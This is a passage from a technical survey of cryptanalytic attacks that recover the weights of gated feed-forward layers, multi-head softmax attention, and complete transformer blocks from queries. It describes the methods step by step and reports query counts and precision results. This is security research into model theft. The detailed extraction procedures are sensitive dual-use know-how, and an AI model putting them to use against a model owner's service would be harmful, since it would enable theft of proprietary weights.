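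Next, the attacker measures O at small and large inputs, and fits the size of each gate's weights and the products of value and outgoing weights to those measurements. This leaves only the gates' signs unknown. E is a sum of known terms, each multiplied by an unknown +1 or −1, so the attacker can solve for all the signs together by least squares. For a layer with 3,072 units, this replaces a search through 2³⁰⁷² combinations.

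The same steps work for GeGLU, which uses GELU in place of SiLU, because GELU(s) − GELU(−s) is also s. Only the formula for O changes. A bias in the gate or value sum would break the method, because replacing x with −x would no longer exactly negate the sum. Shi and Fu therefore limit the attack to layers without biases. All the language models they tested use such layers.

### Gated layers from real language models

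Shi and Fu attacked feed-forward layers from published language models, including Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and Google's Gemma-3-1B. They queried each layer separately on their own computers. In some tests, they recovered the weights for only some of the inputs and outputs. The error is the median difference between the copy's output and the target's, relative to the size of the target's output.

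| Layer | Arithmetic | Inputs covered | Hidden units | Outputs covered | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, six layers | FP64 | All 1,024 | 3,072 | 128 | 0.000004–0.0009% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | FP64 | 256 of 2,048 | 8,192 | 128 | 0.2% |
| Gemma-3-1B | FP64 | All 1,152 | 6,912 | All 1,152 | 0.5% |
| T5-v1.1-small | FP32 | 192 | 1,024 | All 512 | 0.3% |
| Kshana-170M | FP16 | 192 | 1,536 | 576 | 0.9% |
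| Qwen3-0.6B, one layer | BF16 | 192 | 3,072 | 512 | 4.6% |

The Gemma layer has about 24 million weights, around 240 times as many as the largest fully extracted ReLU network. Like that network, it has only one hidden layer, so the result extends the evidence to wider networks but not to deeper ones. The copy is also much less exact than the ReLU copy, with an error of 5.6% on the worst test input.

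Measuring full Hessians for the 1,024 inputs of a Qwen layer would have taken 268 million queries, so Shi and Fu set all but 192 inputs to zero, recovered the weights on those, and then added up to 192 inputs at a time. Once the first weights are known, each extension needs only the Hessian's effect along selected directions. The number of queries for each such measurement grows in proportion to the number of inputs rather than its square.

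The whole procedure, including the choice between candidate copies, took about 28.5 million queries for each of three Qwen layers, or roughly four per recovered weight. It also needed some manual judgment. Shi and Fu chose the size of each extension by trial, and one of the six Qwen layers needed a separate repair after its error stopped falling.

In one case, the attack recovered most of the stored numbers exactly. The Llama layer stores its weights in BF16 but computed in FP64 for this test. After extending the recovery to 512 inputs, Shi and Fu rounded their estimates to BF16, and 81% of the 9.4 million recovered weights matched the stored ones. The storage format also helps resolve the ambiguity between value and outgoing weights. Most ways of splitting the product between them give numbers that BF16 can't represent exactly, so the attacker chooses the split that rounding changes least.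 Shi and Fu's comparison ignored differences due to the remaining ambiguity, such as multiplying one set of weights by a power of two and dividing the other by it.

Results were much worse when the layer itself computed in BF16, with only 2% of the recovered Qwen weights matching exactly. The typical gate direction was still recovered almost perfectly, but the worst had a cosine of 0.05 with its true counterpart, so the attack had essentially missed at least one unit. The FP16 run also missed at least one. The rows of the table also differ in model and in the inputs covered, so comparing their errors doesn't isolate the effect of precision.

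### Whole networks and isolated layers

The attacks by Asselineau et al. and by Qi et al. target whole networks, and the attacker controls only the first layer's input and sees only the final output. The attacks by Hasan and Vassilev and by Shi and Fu target a single feed-forward layer, and the attacker chooses the exact vector that enters the layer and sees the exact vector that leaves it. A customer who sends text to a language model does not have this access, but Hasan and Vassilev suggest that an attacker might have it where a service splits a model into parts that can run independently.

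Direct access makes extraction easier partly because the attacker doesn't have to work through imperfect copies of earlier layers. Shi and Fu recovered six Qwen layers, each from its own queries, so an error in one could not spread to the next. Hasan and Vassilev likewise recovered at least 81% of the directions in each of one target's four blocks with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, and found no sign that later blocks were harder. This result doesn't show that the attack would still work if it had to go through earlier blocks, because the method treated every block as if it were the first.

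The attacker can also send vectors that a complete model might never produce. To find the size of the gate weights in the high-precision Qwen tests, Shi and Fu used inputs with coordinates of around 30. In a complete transformer, RMSNorm would prevent inputs this large unless its gains were very large. An attacker outside the model might have to estimate the size of the weights from a narrower range of inputs, where rounding errors matter more.

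Normalization causes a further problem for curvature methods. If the attacker's input passes through normalization first, the normalization adds its own curvature, which the attacker must separate from the neurons' curvature. Hasan and Vassilev avoided this by querying the layer after the normalization step. They point out that a residual connection is harmless because it adds a linear term, which has no second derivative.

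Later blocks transform the layer's output before an attacker can see it. Shi and Fu describe recovering a layer's outputs from a model's final outputs as an unsolved problem. Zheng and colleagues have since recovered a SwiGLU layer inside a complete transformer block, but their attacker still sees that block's output directly.

Even with direct access, one layer of a small model requires many queries. Shi and Fu calculate that sending 9.9 to 28.5 million queries one after another, at 10 to 100 milliseconds each, would take between 27 hours and 33 days.

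## Softmax attention: what queries can identify and how it is recovered

Attention differs from the layers discussed so far because its output depends on several vectors at once, one for each token. This helps the attacker, who can choose how many tokens to send and can make most of them identical. Extracting a single attention head is easy and takes about one query per unknown value. Extraction is much harder with several heads, and one published method usually fails on layers with four, even when the target returns its outputs in FP64.

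### The products that determine a head's output

An attention head has four weight matrices. The query matrix converts the last token into a short vector, and the key matrix does the same for every token. (This "query" is unrelated to the queries an attacker sends.) A token's score is the dot product of its key vector with the last token's query vector, and softmax turns the scores into weights. The value matrix converts each token into another short vector, and the head uses the weights to average these value vectors. The output matrix converts the average back to full width.

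Suppose each token has two numbers and the head's short vectors have only one. The query weights are (1, 2) and the key weights are (3, 1). If the last token is (1, 1), its query is 3. The token (2, 0) has a key of 6, so its score is 3 × 6 = 18. With query weights of (2, 4) and key weights of (1.5, 0.5), the same tokens give 6 × 3 = 18. The score depends only on the products of one query weight and one key weight, which form the matrix S:

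S = (3, 1; 6, 2)

With wider heads, there are more ways to change the weights without changing the attention scores. For example, rotating all the query and key vectors by the same angle doesn't change their dot products. More generally, Zheng and colleagues explain that if these vectors have length r, multiplying the query matrix by any invertible r × r matrix has no effect on the scores if the key matrix absorbs the inverse. For r = 128, this leaves 16,384 numbers that no query can determine. The same argument applies to the value and output matrices.

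Most proofs about attention assume that the attacker sees a single number instead of an output vector. The product of the value and output matrices then shrinks to a vector v, and the head computes

output = Σᵢ αᵢ·(xᵢ·v)

where αᵢ is the softmax weight of token xᵢ, computed from the scores q S xᵢᵀ, and q is the last token. This simplified head has no normalization, no residual connection and no information about the order of the tokens.

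### Turning softmax into a sigmoid

*Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) gave the first proof that an attacker can recover S and v exactly. Its algorithm uses sequences of only one or two tokens.

When the input is a single token x, softmax gives it a weight of 1, so the output is x·v. If d is the number of coordinates in a token, d queries are then enough to recover v.

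The attacker then sends two tokens, q + u and q. The weight on the first depends only on the difference between the two scores, which is q S uᵀ. The output is

q·v + σ(q S uᵀ)·(u·v)

where σ is the sigmoid. The attacker already knows q·v and u·v and can solve for the weight α. Inverting the sigmoid gives the score difference, ln(α/(1 − α)).

For example, if a target has v = (2, 1) and S = (1, −1; 0.5, 2), the one-token queries (1, 0) and (0, 1) return 2 and 1, the entries of v. Four more queries recover S.

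| First token | Last token | Output | Weight on first token | Score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (1, 0) | 3.4621 | 0.7311 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 2.2689 | 0.2689 | −1 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 2.2449 | 0.6225 | 0.5 |
| (0, 2) | (0, 1) | 1.8808 | 0.8808 | 2 |

In the first row, the tokens differ by u = (1, 0), so u·v = 2. The output exceeds q·v = 2 by 1.4621, and dividing this difference by u·v gives the weight, 0.7311. The last column contains the four entries of S.

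The attack takes d² + d queries, as many as there are unknowns. If an entry of v is zero, the corresponding u·v is also zero and the attacker can't divide by it, but adding a second coordinate to u solves this. If all of v is zero, the head always outputs zero, so S has no effect.

Real heads have short query and key vectors, so the entries of S aren't independent. With r = 128 and d = 4,096, S has 16.8 million entries but only about a million degrees of freedom. Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that a number of queries proportional to r·d is enough to recover such a matrix. The attacker measures q S uᵀ for random q and u, then looks among the matrices that fit all the measurements for the one with the smallest nuclear norm, a quantity that tends to be small for low-rank matrices. The theorem doesn't give the constant of proportionality or rule out a method that needs fewer queries.

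Bhattamishra and colleagues find the algorithm's simplicity somewhat surprising. A ReLU network with one hidden layer also consists of a matrix, a vector and one simple nonlinear function, but is much harder to extract exactly. An attacker can isolate a ReLU neuron's weights only at its kink, which may be hidden in a narrow bump. A softmax weight depends on S almost everywhere, so the attacker doesn't have to search for anything.

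However, the comparison is a little unfair to ReLU networks, because a hidden layer adds up the outputs of many neurons, while one head with two tokens contains a single sigmoid. An attention layer with several heads is a closer match because the attacker also sees only a sum.

### Noisy outputs and yes-or-no answers

Inverting the sigmoid works badly when the weight is close to 0 or 1. If the 2 in the target's matrix S were an 8, the last query in the table would return 1.9997. If the target then rounded its outputs to two decimals, the attacker would see 2.00, compute a weight of exactly 1, and get an infinite score difference.

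The attacker can avoid this by choosing tokens that are closer together. With u = (0, 0.1), the true score difference is 0.8 and the rounded output is 1.07. The attacker computes a weight of 0.7 and estimates the entry as 8.5, which is rough but close enough to be useful.

Bhattamishra and colleagues choose the tokens so that every score difference lies between −½ and ½. An error in the weight then grows at most fivefold when the attacker inverts the sigmoid. They prove that the total error in S will be at most ε if v has length at most 1 and every output is accurate to within

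μ·ε / (80·W²·d)

Here W is an upper limit on the size of S (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and μ is the smallest absolute value among the nonzero entries of v. For d = 1,024, W = 32, μ = 0.001 and ε = 0.1, the outputs must be accurate to about 10⁻¹². FP64 is precise enough for this, but FP32 isn't. The formula covers the worst case, so the attack may often succeed with less precise outputs.

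The attack can work even if the target reveals only whether its output is positive. The attacker uses binary search to find the scale of a two-token input at which the output changes sign, then calculates an entry of S from that scale. Since the sign doesn't depend on the length of v, the attacker can recover only v's direction.

The bound on the number of queries is polynomial, but it exceeds 10²⁵ for d = 64, W = 8, μ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, leaving out a constant factor. Almost all of these queries are used to estimate v by averaging the answers to random one-token inputs. Binary search should need far fewer queries for that step too, so the bound is probably a poor estimate of how many an attacker would need.

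### Different heads, same function

With several heads, the weights may not be unique even after multiplying the matrices together. Suppose two heads have the same S, and their value vectors are (5, −3) and (−3, 4). They always give the tokens the same attention weights, so together they act like one head with the value vector (2, 1). Two heads with this S and value vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) would produce the same output. Bhattamishra and colleagues used examples of this kind to show that queries can't determine the weights of multi-head attention in general.

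The single-head method also fails when the heads differ. Each two-token query returns a sum of sigmoids, one per head, which the attacker can't invert. Bhattamishra and colleagues could separate the heads only by assuming that each head responds to its own subspace of the input, orthogonal to the others, and that the attacker knows these subspaces. The attacker could then send tokens that affect one head at a time, but a trained model's heads need not be arranged this way.

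Two papers from August 2026 dropped this assumption. Wang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Multi-Head Softmax Attention Models*, define a canonical representative, which stands for all the sets of heads that compute the same function, and give a polynomial-time algorithm for recovering it. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, construct such a form in three steps:

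1. Group the heads that have the same S.
2. Replace each group with one head whose value vector is the sum of the group's value vectors.
3. Remove any head whose value vector is now zero.

Kim and Kim prove that merging heads in this way removes all ambiguity except the order of the heads. If two attention layers give the same output for every three-token input, they have the same canonical form, so they also agree on longer inputs. An attacker who recovers the canonical form therefore has a functionally equivalent copy.

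Two heads in a trained model are unlikely to have exactly the same S, so the canonical form would normally include every head. Heads with nearly the same S are a bigger problem, because the attacker needs very precise outputs to tell them apart.

### Separating the heads by repeating a token

According to Zheng and colleagues, both August papers separate the heads with repeated tokens. The attacker sends q + u followed by m copies of q. Each copy has the same score, so the first token's weight in a given head is r/(m + r), where r = exp(q S uᵀ). Subtracting the output for q alone leaves

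R(m) = Σₕ cₕ·rₕ / (m + rₕ)

where the sum runs over the heads and cₕ is u·v for head h.

Suppose there are two heads, with r = 1 and c = 2 for the first and r = 3 and c = 1 for the second. Then

R(m) = 2/(m + 1) + 3/(m + 3) = (5m + 9) / (m² + 4m + 3)

The attacker doesn't know the coefficients 5, 9, 4 and 3. They measure R with one, two, three and four copies of q, and get 1.75, 1.2667, 1 and 0.8286. These values give four linear equations in the coefficients, which the attacker solves.

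Next, the attacker finds the poles, which are the values of m that make the denominator zero. Here they are −1 and −3. A token can't appear a negative number of times in a real sequence, but the poles still show that r is 1 for one head and 3 for the other. The logarithms of these r values are the scores, 0 and 1.10, and the numerator gives the values of c. With H heads, the attacker needs 2H such measurements for each choice of q and u.

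Every set of measurements gives the heads in an unknown order, but the attacker can match them across two directions by also measuring the directions' sum. Suppose direction u₁ gives scores of 0 and 1.1, u₂ gives 0.5 and −0.3, and u₁ + u₂ gives 0.5 and 0.8. Scores add within each head, so 0 and 0.5 come from one head, and 1.1 and −0.3 from the other. The opposite pairing would have given −0.3 and 1.6.

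Kim and Kim's complete attack takes 4Hd² − 2H + 1 queries, or about four per unknown value. If the outputs are exact and the attacker chooses the directions at random, it succeeds with probability 1. For heads with short query and key vectors, a variant needs a number of queries proportional to H·r·d.

The method requires identical copies to have identical scores. Most language models encode each token's position, which would generally give copies in different places different scores, so the formula wouldn't apply directly to those models.

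### Why rounding matters so much

Suppose the target in the example rounded the four measurements to four significant digits: 1.750, 1.267, 1.000 and 0.8286. Each is within 0.03% of its exact value, but the attacker now gets 1.18 and 3.78 for r instead of 1 and 3, errors of 18% and 26%. With three significant digits, one value of r comes out as −7.3, which is impossible for an exponential.

The errors grow because 1/(m + 1) and 1/(m + 3) have similarly shaped curves. Quite different combinations of such curves can have nearly the same values at m = 1, 2, 3 and 4. Each additional head adds another similar curve.

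Kim and Kim tested this on layers with random weights, rounding the outputs to FP64. They did the attacker's calculations with 180 digits, so the failures came from the rounded outputs. A run succeeded if it recovered every head's S and v with a total error below 0.01 per head. The basic attack calculates some of the one-token outputs from its own estimates of v. The last column shows the results when the attack queried all of these outputs directly.

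| Numbers per token | Heads | Successes in 100, basic attack | Successes in 100, extra queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 99 | 100 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 31 |
| 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

In another experiment, Kim and Kim added a small amount of noise to very precise outputs. The error in the recovered weights was typically about 7 million times the noise for two heads with three numbers per token, and about 10¹⁵ times the noise for four heads with four numbers per token. In the four-head case, FP64's rounding error of around 10⁻¹⁶ would cause an error of about 0.1 in the weights.

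When the target returned its outputs with 180 digits, the attack succeeded on all 800 layers tested. The largest had eight heads, 128 numbers per token and 132,096 unknown parameters, and recovering it took 524,273 queries. With tokens of this size, the attack typically lost about 32 digits of accuracy with four heads and about 67 with eight, while FP64 provides only about 16. Doubling the token size from 64 to 128 increased the loss by no more than four digits. The number of heads is therefore a much bigger obstacle than token size, at least for this method.

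Wang and colleagues recovered an attention layer with six heads and eight numbers per token to an accuracy of 2⁻⁵¹, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶. Zheng and colleagues list the test's precision as FP64. This result is hard to reconcile with the failures of Kim and Kim's attack, which did not recover any of 100 layers with the same token size and only four heads.

The targets' weights or the choice of queries could explain the difference. Kim and Kim used the same scale of u for every target, and they note that the scale affects how much errors grow. One successful extraction also doesn't show how often an attack works. Running both attacks on the same layers would show how much precision the attacker needs.

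The layer that Wang and colleagues extracted has only 432 unknown numbers if the attacker sees one output. Kim and Kim used larger but less realistic layers, because they drew every entry of S independently, whereas the short query and key vectors in a real head restrict S. Neither result shows how much a trained model's heads differ, which largely determines how hard they are to separate.

Some heads cannot be identified from imprecise outputs by any method. Suppose two heads have almost the same S and opposite value vectors, so that their outputs nearly cancel. If what remains is smaller than the rounding error, the attacker may see zero for every permitted input. Kim and Kim prove that another such pair, with completely different weights, could produce exactly the same answers. The attacker therefore cannot recover the weights but could still make a working copy, because leaving out both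 heads would add an error no larger than the rounding error.

An attacker who sees a full output vector should do better than these experiments suggest. Every coordinate of the output has the same poles, so the attacker can estimate them from many sets of measurements at once without sending more queries.

### Attention followed by a feed-forward network

Bhattamishra and colleagues extend their single-head attack to a small transformer in which attention feeds into a ReLU network, without normalization or residual connections. The attacker sends each sequence twice, the second time with every number negated. Each attention score multiplies two tokens, so negating both leaves the score unchanged, and the output of attention only changes sign. Because max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z, subtracting the model's second answer from its first cancels the ReLUs and leaves a linear function of attention's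 output. The attacker can then recover S as before, with twice as many queries.

To recover the feed-forward network, the attacker uses one-token inputs, for which the attention weight is always 1. The output is then that of an ordinary ReLU network applied to the token. Bhattamishra and colleagues assume that the attacker has a separate method for extracting this network.

Kim and Kim extend the approach to several heads and add their own method for the feed-forward network. It finishes with probability 1 if the outputs are exact, but they can't say in advance how many queries it will take.

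The subtraction fails if the ReLU neurons have biases, because max(0, z + b) − max(0, −z + b) doesn't equal z. Wang and colleagues overcame this for a single head and demonstrated the attack with finite-precision outputs.

The attacker sends arbitrary vectors straight into the layer, as in the attacks on isolated feed-forward layers. A customer limited to text can't do this. Zheng and colleagues separate the heads inside a complete transformer block without searching for poles, a method they call numerically fragile.

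## Complete transformer blocks: normalization, residual connections and several layers

In a complete transformer block, the attacker can't put a chosen vector directly into the attention or feed-forward layer, or read what comes out of it. They choose only the token vectors that enter the block and see only

block output = z + G(N(z)), where z = x + attention

As before, x is the last token's incoming vector, N is the second normalization and G is the feed-forward network. At the start, the attacker knows neither z nor G. They could subtract z and study G if they knew z, or work backwards to z if they knew G.

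In a paper dated 3 December 2026, Zheng and colleagues resolved this circular dependency for a single block. They first measure the one part of attention that they can separate from G without knowing G. They use that measurement to isolate G, and then use G to isolate the individual heads. Finally, they adjust all the weights together.

### How much length normalization removes

RMSNorm looks like a serious obstacle because it discards most of a vector's length. If r is the root-mean-square (RMS) size of the incoming vector, the normalized vector, before the gain, has RMS size

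r / √(ε + r²)

where ε is the tiny constant in RMSNorm. With ε = 10⁻⁵, the value in these experiments, the sizes are as follows.

| Incoming size | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized size | 0.032 | 0.302 | 0.688 | 0.953 | 0.999995 | 1.000000 |

Vectors of length 1 and 100 are almost identical after normalization, and exactly identical in 16-bit arithmetic. Below a length of about 0.01, however, the normalized vector still mostly reflects the original length. An attacker who knows ε can invert the formula to find an input with any normalized length below 1. Much of the attack therefore relies on very small inputs, which a customer limited to text can't supply at will.

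### Measuring the sum of the heads

As in the attacks on isolated attention, the attacker starts with single-token inputs. The token gets an attention weight of 1 in every head, so the score matrices S have no effect. If u is the normalized token, each head outputs uC, and the heads together output uM, where M is the sum of all the C matrices. The attacker wants to recover M first, but the block's output also contains G.

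For a SwiGLU network without biases, the attacker removes most of G by querying both x and −x and taking half the difference between the two results, as in Shi and Fu's attack. This cancels the part of the network's output that is the same for both inputs. For small inputs, the rest of that output shrinks with the cube of the input's size, while uM shrinks only linearly.

Suppose each token is a single number, M is 0.5, and the feed-forward network computes 3w·SiLU(2w), as in the earlier example. The attacker sends x = 10⁻⁸ and its negative. Normalization turns x into u = 3.1623 × 10⁻⁶. The block returns 2.3510 × 10⁻⁶ for x and −0.8320 × 10⁻⁶ for −x.

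With only the first answer, the attacker would subtract x (0.01 millionths) from it, divide by u and get 0.74 for M. The same calculation on half the difference between the two answers, 1.5915 millionths, gives 0.5001. With an input ten times smaller, the remaining error would be about a hundred times smaller.

The residual connection helps the attacker here because it adds attention's output to the block's output, so uM appears there directly as well as through G.

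FP16 can't represent a number as small as 10⁻⁸. The attack tests for this with eight queries of size 10⁻¹⁵ or a little more. If the outputs are zero, it switches to sequences of 256 tokens, in which the first one, two or three tokens are copies of a larger vector and the rest are zeros. Because the last token is zero, all its attention scores are zero, so it gives every token a weight of 1/256. Attention therefore scales the vector down inside the block, and the input can stay large enough for FP16 to represent. By comparing one, two and three copies, the attacker can also cancel the largest remaining errors. This method takes six queries per direction instead of two.

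A ReLU network with biases needs a different method, because its output doesn't vanish for small inputs. The attacker uses normalization instead, again ending the sequence with a zero token and varying the fraction of the other tokens that equal a chosen vector. Attention's output grows in proportion to this fraction. The feed-forward network receives only a normalized version of that output, which hardly changes once attention's output is large enough, so the network adds nearly the same amount every time.

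For example, suppose attention contributes 2t, where the attacker knows t but not the factor 2, and the feed-forward network contributes a constant −0.7. At t = 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the block outputs −0.3, 0.1 and 0.5. Each increase of 0.2 in t raises the output by 0.4, so the unknown factor is 2, regardless of the constant. Zheng and colleagues use 12 values of t for each coordinate direction and its opposite, then refit the same outputs to correct for small changes in the normalized vector.

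### Isolating the feed-forward network

Once the attacker knows M, each one-token query reveals an input to the feed-forward network G and the corresponding output. For any token x, the attacker can compute z = x + uM and normalize it to get G's input, then subtract z from the block's output to get G's output. These input-output pairs give the attacker close to the direct access that Shi and Fu assumed.

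Zheng and colleagues begin the next step by training an imitation, because 16-bit rounding would ruin the usual measurements of slopes or second derivatives from nearby inputs. For a ReLU network with m neurons, they fit a network with 2m neurons to thousands of widely spaced inputs and their outputs. An imitation with only m neurons often gets stuck in a solution that misses some of the target's neurons. The extra neurons make this less likely, though several may end up representing the same target neuron.

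The attacker can merge such duplicates. If two fitted neurons switch at the same surface, where s = 0, their contributions might be

4·max(0, s) + 3·max(0, −s) = 7·max(0, s) − 3s

The combined kink of 7 belongs to a single neuron in the target. If the coefficients had been 4 and −4, the kinks would have cancelled, meaning the target has no neuron there. Zheng and colleagues prove that if the imitation matches the target exactly throughout a region, every target neuron that switches in that region appears among the merged neurons with the right outgoing weights, and all other kinks cancel.

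The attack keeps the m surfaces whose kinks have the largest effect on the sampled outputs. The leftover linear terms, such as −3s, give a set of equations for the signs. The attacker solves these equations and trains an m-neuron network from that starting point. The proof doesn't guarantee that training will find a close enough match, but in the experiments it did for every random target, with up to 1,024 neurons.

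For SwiGLU, the attack largely follows Shi and Fu but gets its second derivatives from a fitted network. The fitted network is a known formula, so differentiating it doesn't magnify rounding errors as finite differences with small steps do. The error in the derivatives therefore depends only on how good the fit is.

Training an imitation and recovering weights began as competing ways to copy a model. This attack trains an imitation as a step towards recovering the weights, which is possible because the imitation has the same mathematical form as the target.

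### Recovering the individual heads

With G known, the attacker can send longer sequences, work backwards from the output to z, and subtract the last token to get the attention output. However, several values of z may give the same output. For example, if the feed-forward network returns z² and there is no normalization, the output is z + z², which equals 2 for both z = 1 and z = −2.

Negating every token in the sequence shows whether z was 1 or −2. The attention weights stay the same, as in the attack by Bhattamishra and colleagues, and only the sign of z changes. The negated sequence therefore returns −1 + 1 = 0 if z was 1, and 2 + 4 = 6 if z was −2.

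In a real block, z has many coordinates, and the attacker needs a good first guess. A sequence of identical tokens provides one, because every head then returns the same result as for a single token, which makes z easy to calculate. If necessary, the attacker can change the tokens gradually towards the desired sequence and update z at each step. In the experiments, the attack never required these intermediate steps for blocks with 64 or more numbers per token. The attack also uses 16 queries with identical tokens to measure the target's rounding error and sets its tolerance to match, so the same program works for all four number formats.

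The attacker now has attention's output, but it is still the sum of all the heads. To separate them, the attacker sends seven tokens whose normalized values are

q + a₁u, q − a₁u, q + a₂u, q − a₂u, q + a₃u, q − a₃u, q

for a direction u and three known distances. Within each head, the weighted average of these tokens is q + ψ(t)·u. Here t = q S uᵀ, and ψ is a known function with ψ(−t) = −ψ(t). Subtracting the known qM leaves

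Σₕ ψ(tₕ)·uCₕ

This is the formula of a small feed-forward network with one hidden layer. Each head acts as a neuron with the smooth activation ψ, incoming weights that depend on S, and outgoing weights uC. A layer with eight heads becomes a network with eight neurons, and the attacker can separate the heads much as they would separate neurons in other smooth networks. The derivatives at different values of q mix the same eight matrices in different proportions, so the attacker can recover the individual matrices. To limit the effect of rounding, the attacker calculates the derivatives from a polynomial fitted to many outputs.

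This gives only the direction of each vector uC, but the vectors must add up to uM. For example, if the directions for two heads are (1, 0) and (1, 1), and uM is (5, 3), the vectors must be (2, 0) and (3, 3).

These vectors describe the heads along one direction u. To find the rest of each C, the attacker uses two-token sequences and chooses the last token so that moving the first along u changes only one head's score. They then add a second displacement v in one query, subtract it in another, and compare the answers. After the attacker removes the components along the known vectors, the other heads' contributions cancel.

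The result is slightly wrong because v also changes the chosen head's score by an unknown amount. If u changes the score by 2 and v by 0.2, the error is 0.4%, which the final stage can correct. Each run removes some components, so the attacker repeats the procedure for three choices of u to recover them.

The attacker recovers the score matrices last. Once they know every C, they know which vector each head adds to a two-token answer and can solve for how strongly each head responded. One sequence therefore gives a score measurement for every head.

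In the largest blocks, each S has 65,536 entries, but the head's query and key vectors have only 32 numbers, so a few rows and columns of S determine the rest. For example, in the matrix S = (3, 1; 6, 2) from the previous section, the first row and first column determine that the last entry is 6 × 1 / 3 = 2. For the largest blocks, the attack measures 64 combinations of rows and 64 of columns.

Kim and Kim's attack usually failed on four heads even in FP64, whereas this one separated eight heads in BF16. Much of the difference is probably because Kim and Kim's attacker receives one number per query, while the attacker here receives 256 in the largest blocks. Eight random vectors in 256 dimensions are almost at right angles, which makes the heads easy to tell apart by direction. Trained heads whose outputs point in similar directions would be harder to separate.

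### Refinement and the number of queries

The final stage is the joint fit described in the section on rounding. It first adjusts the heads while keeping the feed-forward network fixed, then adjusts everything. Zheng and colleagues report the errors in the heads and the feed-forward network only after this stage, so the results don't show how much of the accuracy depends on it.

The largest blocks had 256 numbers per token, eight heads and 1,024 hidden units. With the attack's default settings, the queries are divided as follows.

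| Stage | ReLU block | SwiGLU block |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the heads | 6,144 | 32,776 |
| Feed-forward network | 163,840 | 36,864 |
| Individual heads | 185,648 | 185,648 |
| Joint refinement | 12,800 | 12,800 |
| Total | 368,432 | 268,088 |

The SwiGLU block needed another 65,536 queries in FP16 because of the diluted sequences. The ReLU block has 788,224 parameters and the SwiGLU block has 1,049,088, so the totals in the table come to 0.47 and 0.26 queries per parameter. The 2020 attack on a ReLU network with one hidden layer needed about 30 queries per parameter.

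That comparison makes the newer attack look more efficient than it is, because each of its queries returns 256 numbers instead of one. It received about 120 numbers per parameter for the ReLU block and 65 for the SwiGLU block, more than the 2020 attack did.

Longer answers also explain almost all of the steep fall in queries per parameter as the blocks get larger. In the smallest blocks, with 16 numbers per token, the attack took 5.8 queries per parameter for ReLU and 5.2 for SwiGLU. From the smallest blocks to the largest, the amount of numbers received per parameter rose from 93 to 120 for ReLU and fell from 83 to 65 for SwiGLU. This is still a favourable result for the attacker, because the information needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

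### Results from FP64 to BF16

Zheng and colleagues tested five block sizes with both types of feed-forward network in all four number formats. For each pairing of network type and number format, they attacked two targets with random weights at each of the four smaller sizes and one at the largest. All 72 runs succeeded. The attacker knew the architecture, every dimension and the value of ε, could send any sequence of real-valued vectors within set limits, and received the full output vector for the last token.

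The paper has the label "Substantial AI contribution" under the rules of the International Association for Cryptologic Research. Language models helped write the text, derive and check the proofs, and program the experiments. The human authors say they directed and verified all this work.

The table shows relative errors for the largest ReLU block. The output error was measured on 256 random five-token sequences that the attack had not used.

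| Target's arithmetic | Worst neuron | Worst head | Block output |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| FP32 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 7 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| FP16 | 1.2% | 0.14% | 0.08% |
| BF16 | 3.1% | 1.1% | 0.7% |

The largest SwiGLU block had an output error of 0.8% in BF16, the highest of any run. Block size had little effect on this error. Between the smallest and largest ReLU blocks, the parameter count grew 370-fold, while the BF16 output error rose only from 0.5% to 0.7%.

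A single rounding step in BF16 can change a number by 0.4%, so these copies are about as close to the target as the target's arithmetic allows. Some of the measured error comes from the target's rounding at every step, which would have made even an FP64 copy with correct weights differ from it.

The recovered weights are less accurate than the outputs they produce. In the smallest ReLU block in BF16, the worst neuron's weights were off by 8.9%, although the output error was 0.5%. The output is a sum over many neurons, so an error in one has a limited effect, and errors in different neurons can partly cancel. The weight errors would matter little to an attacker who wants a working copy, but would cause more trouble for one who wants to read the weights themselves, for example to compare them with another model's.

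The random weights probably made extraction easier. The ReLU neurons had biases of around 0.2, and normalization allowed their weighted sums to reach a typical size of about 1, so the attacker could easily find inputs that switched nearly every neuron on or off. The persistent and rarely active neurons that hindered extraction from trained ReLU networks would have been very uncommon.

Some evidence for gated layers comes from trained weights. Shi and Fu's BF16 attack on a layer from Qwen3-0.6B missed at least one unit, even with direct access to the layer. The SwiGLU attack here missed none, and its worst unit in the largest block was off by only 0.8% in BF16. The two attacks use different methods, so the weights may not fully explain the difference in results. Running the newer attack on a trained block would be an obvious way to check.

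### More than one block

The attack can recover a block's weights only if the attacker sees that block's output. With two blocks in a row, even the first stage of the attack can't separate their effects. Suppose the first SwiGLU block multiplies tiny inputs by 2 and the second multiplies them by 3. Sending x and −x reveals the product, 6, but factors of 1 and 6 would give the same result. Ending the sequence with a zero token doesn't help in the second block either, because the first block has already changed that token.

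Single-token inputs remain useful because softmax gives the token a weight of 1 in every block. But the attacker must still separate a deep network into its alternating M matrices and feed-forward networks.

An attacker who could see the vectors passing between blocks would avoid this problem by extracting each block separately. Secure-inference protocols let a customer use a company's model without showing the company their input or seeing the model's weights, but some of them expose the model's intermediate values in shuffled order. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, recover transformer weights from these shuffled values, so their attack needs more than the model's final output.

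In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Multilayer Transformers*, which appeared in November, Lin, Ma and colleagues (2026) use a transformer's final outputs to attack several of its layers. According to Zheng and colleagues, the method scales the input to separate the layers, then uses the coefficients of the response to work out how the layers interact.

The structure of a transformer suggests why scaling helps. Suppose the attacker multiplies the input x by a large number s. The residual connections carry s·x to the output, but each layer receives a normalized vector, so the amount it adds doesn't grow with s. The first layer's addition is tiny compared with s·x and hardly changes the direction of what the second layer receives. Both layers therefore respond almost as if they had received x alone. One coordinate of the output might be

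s + 5 + 3/s

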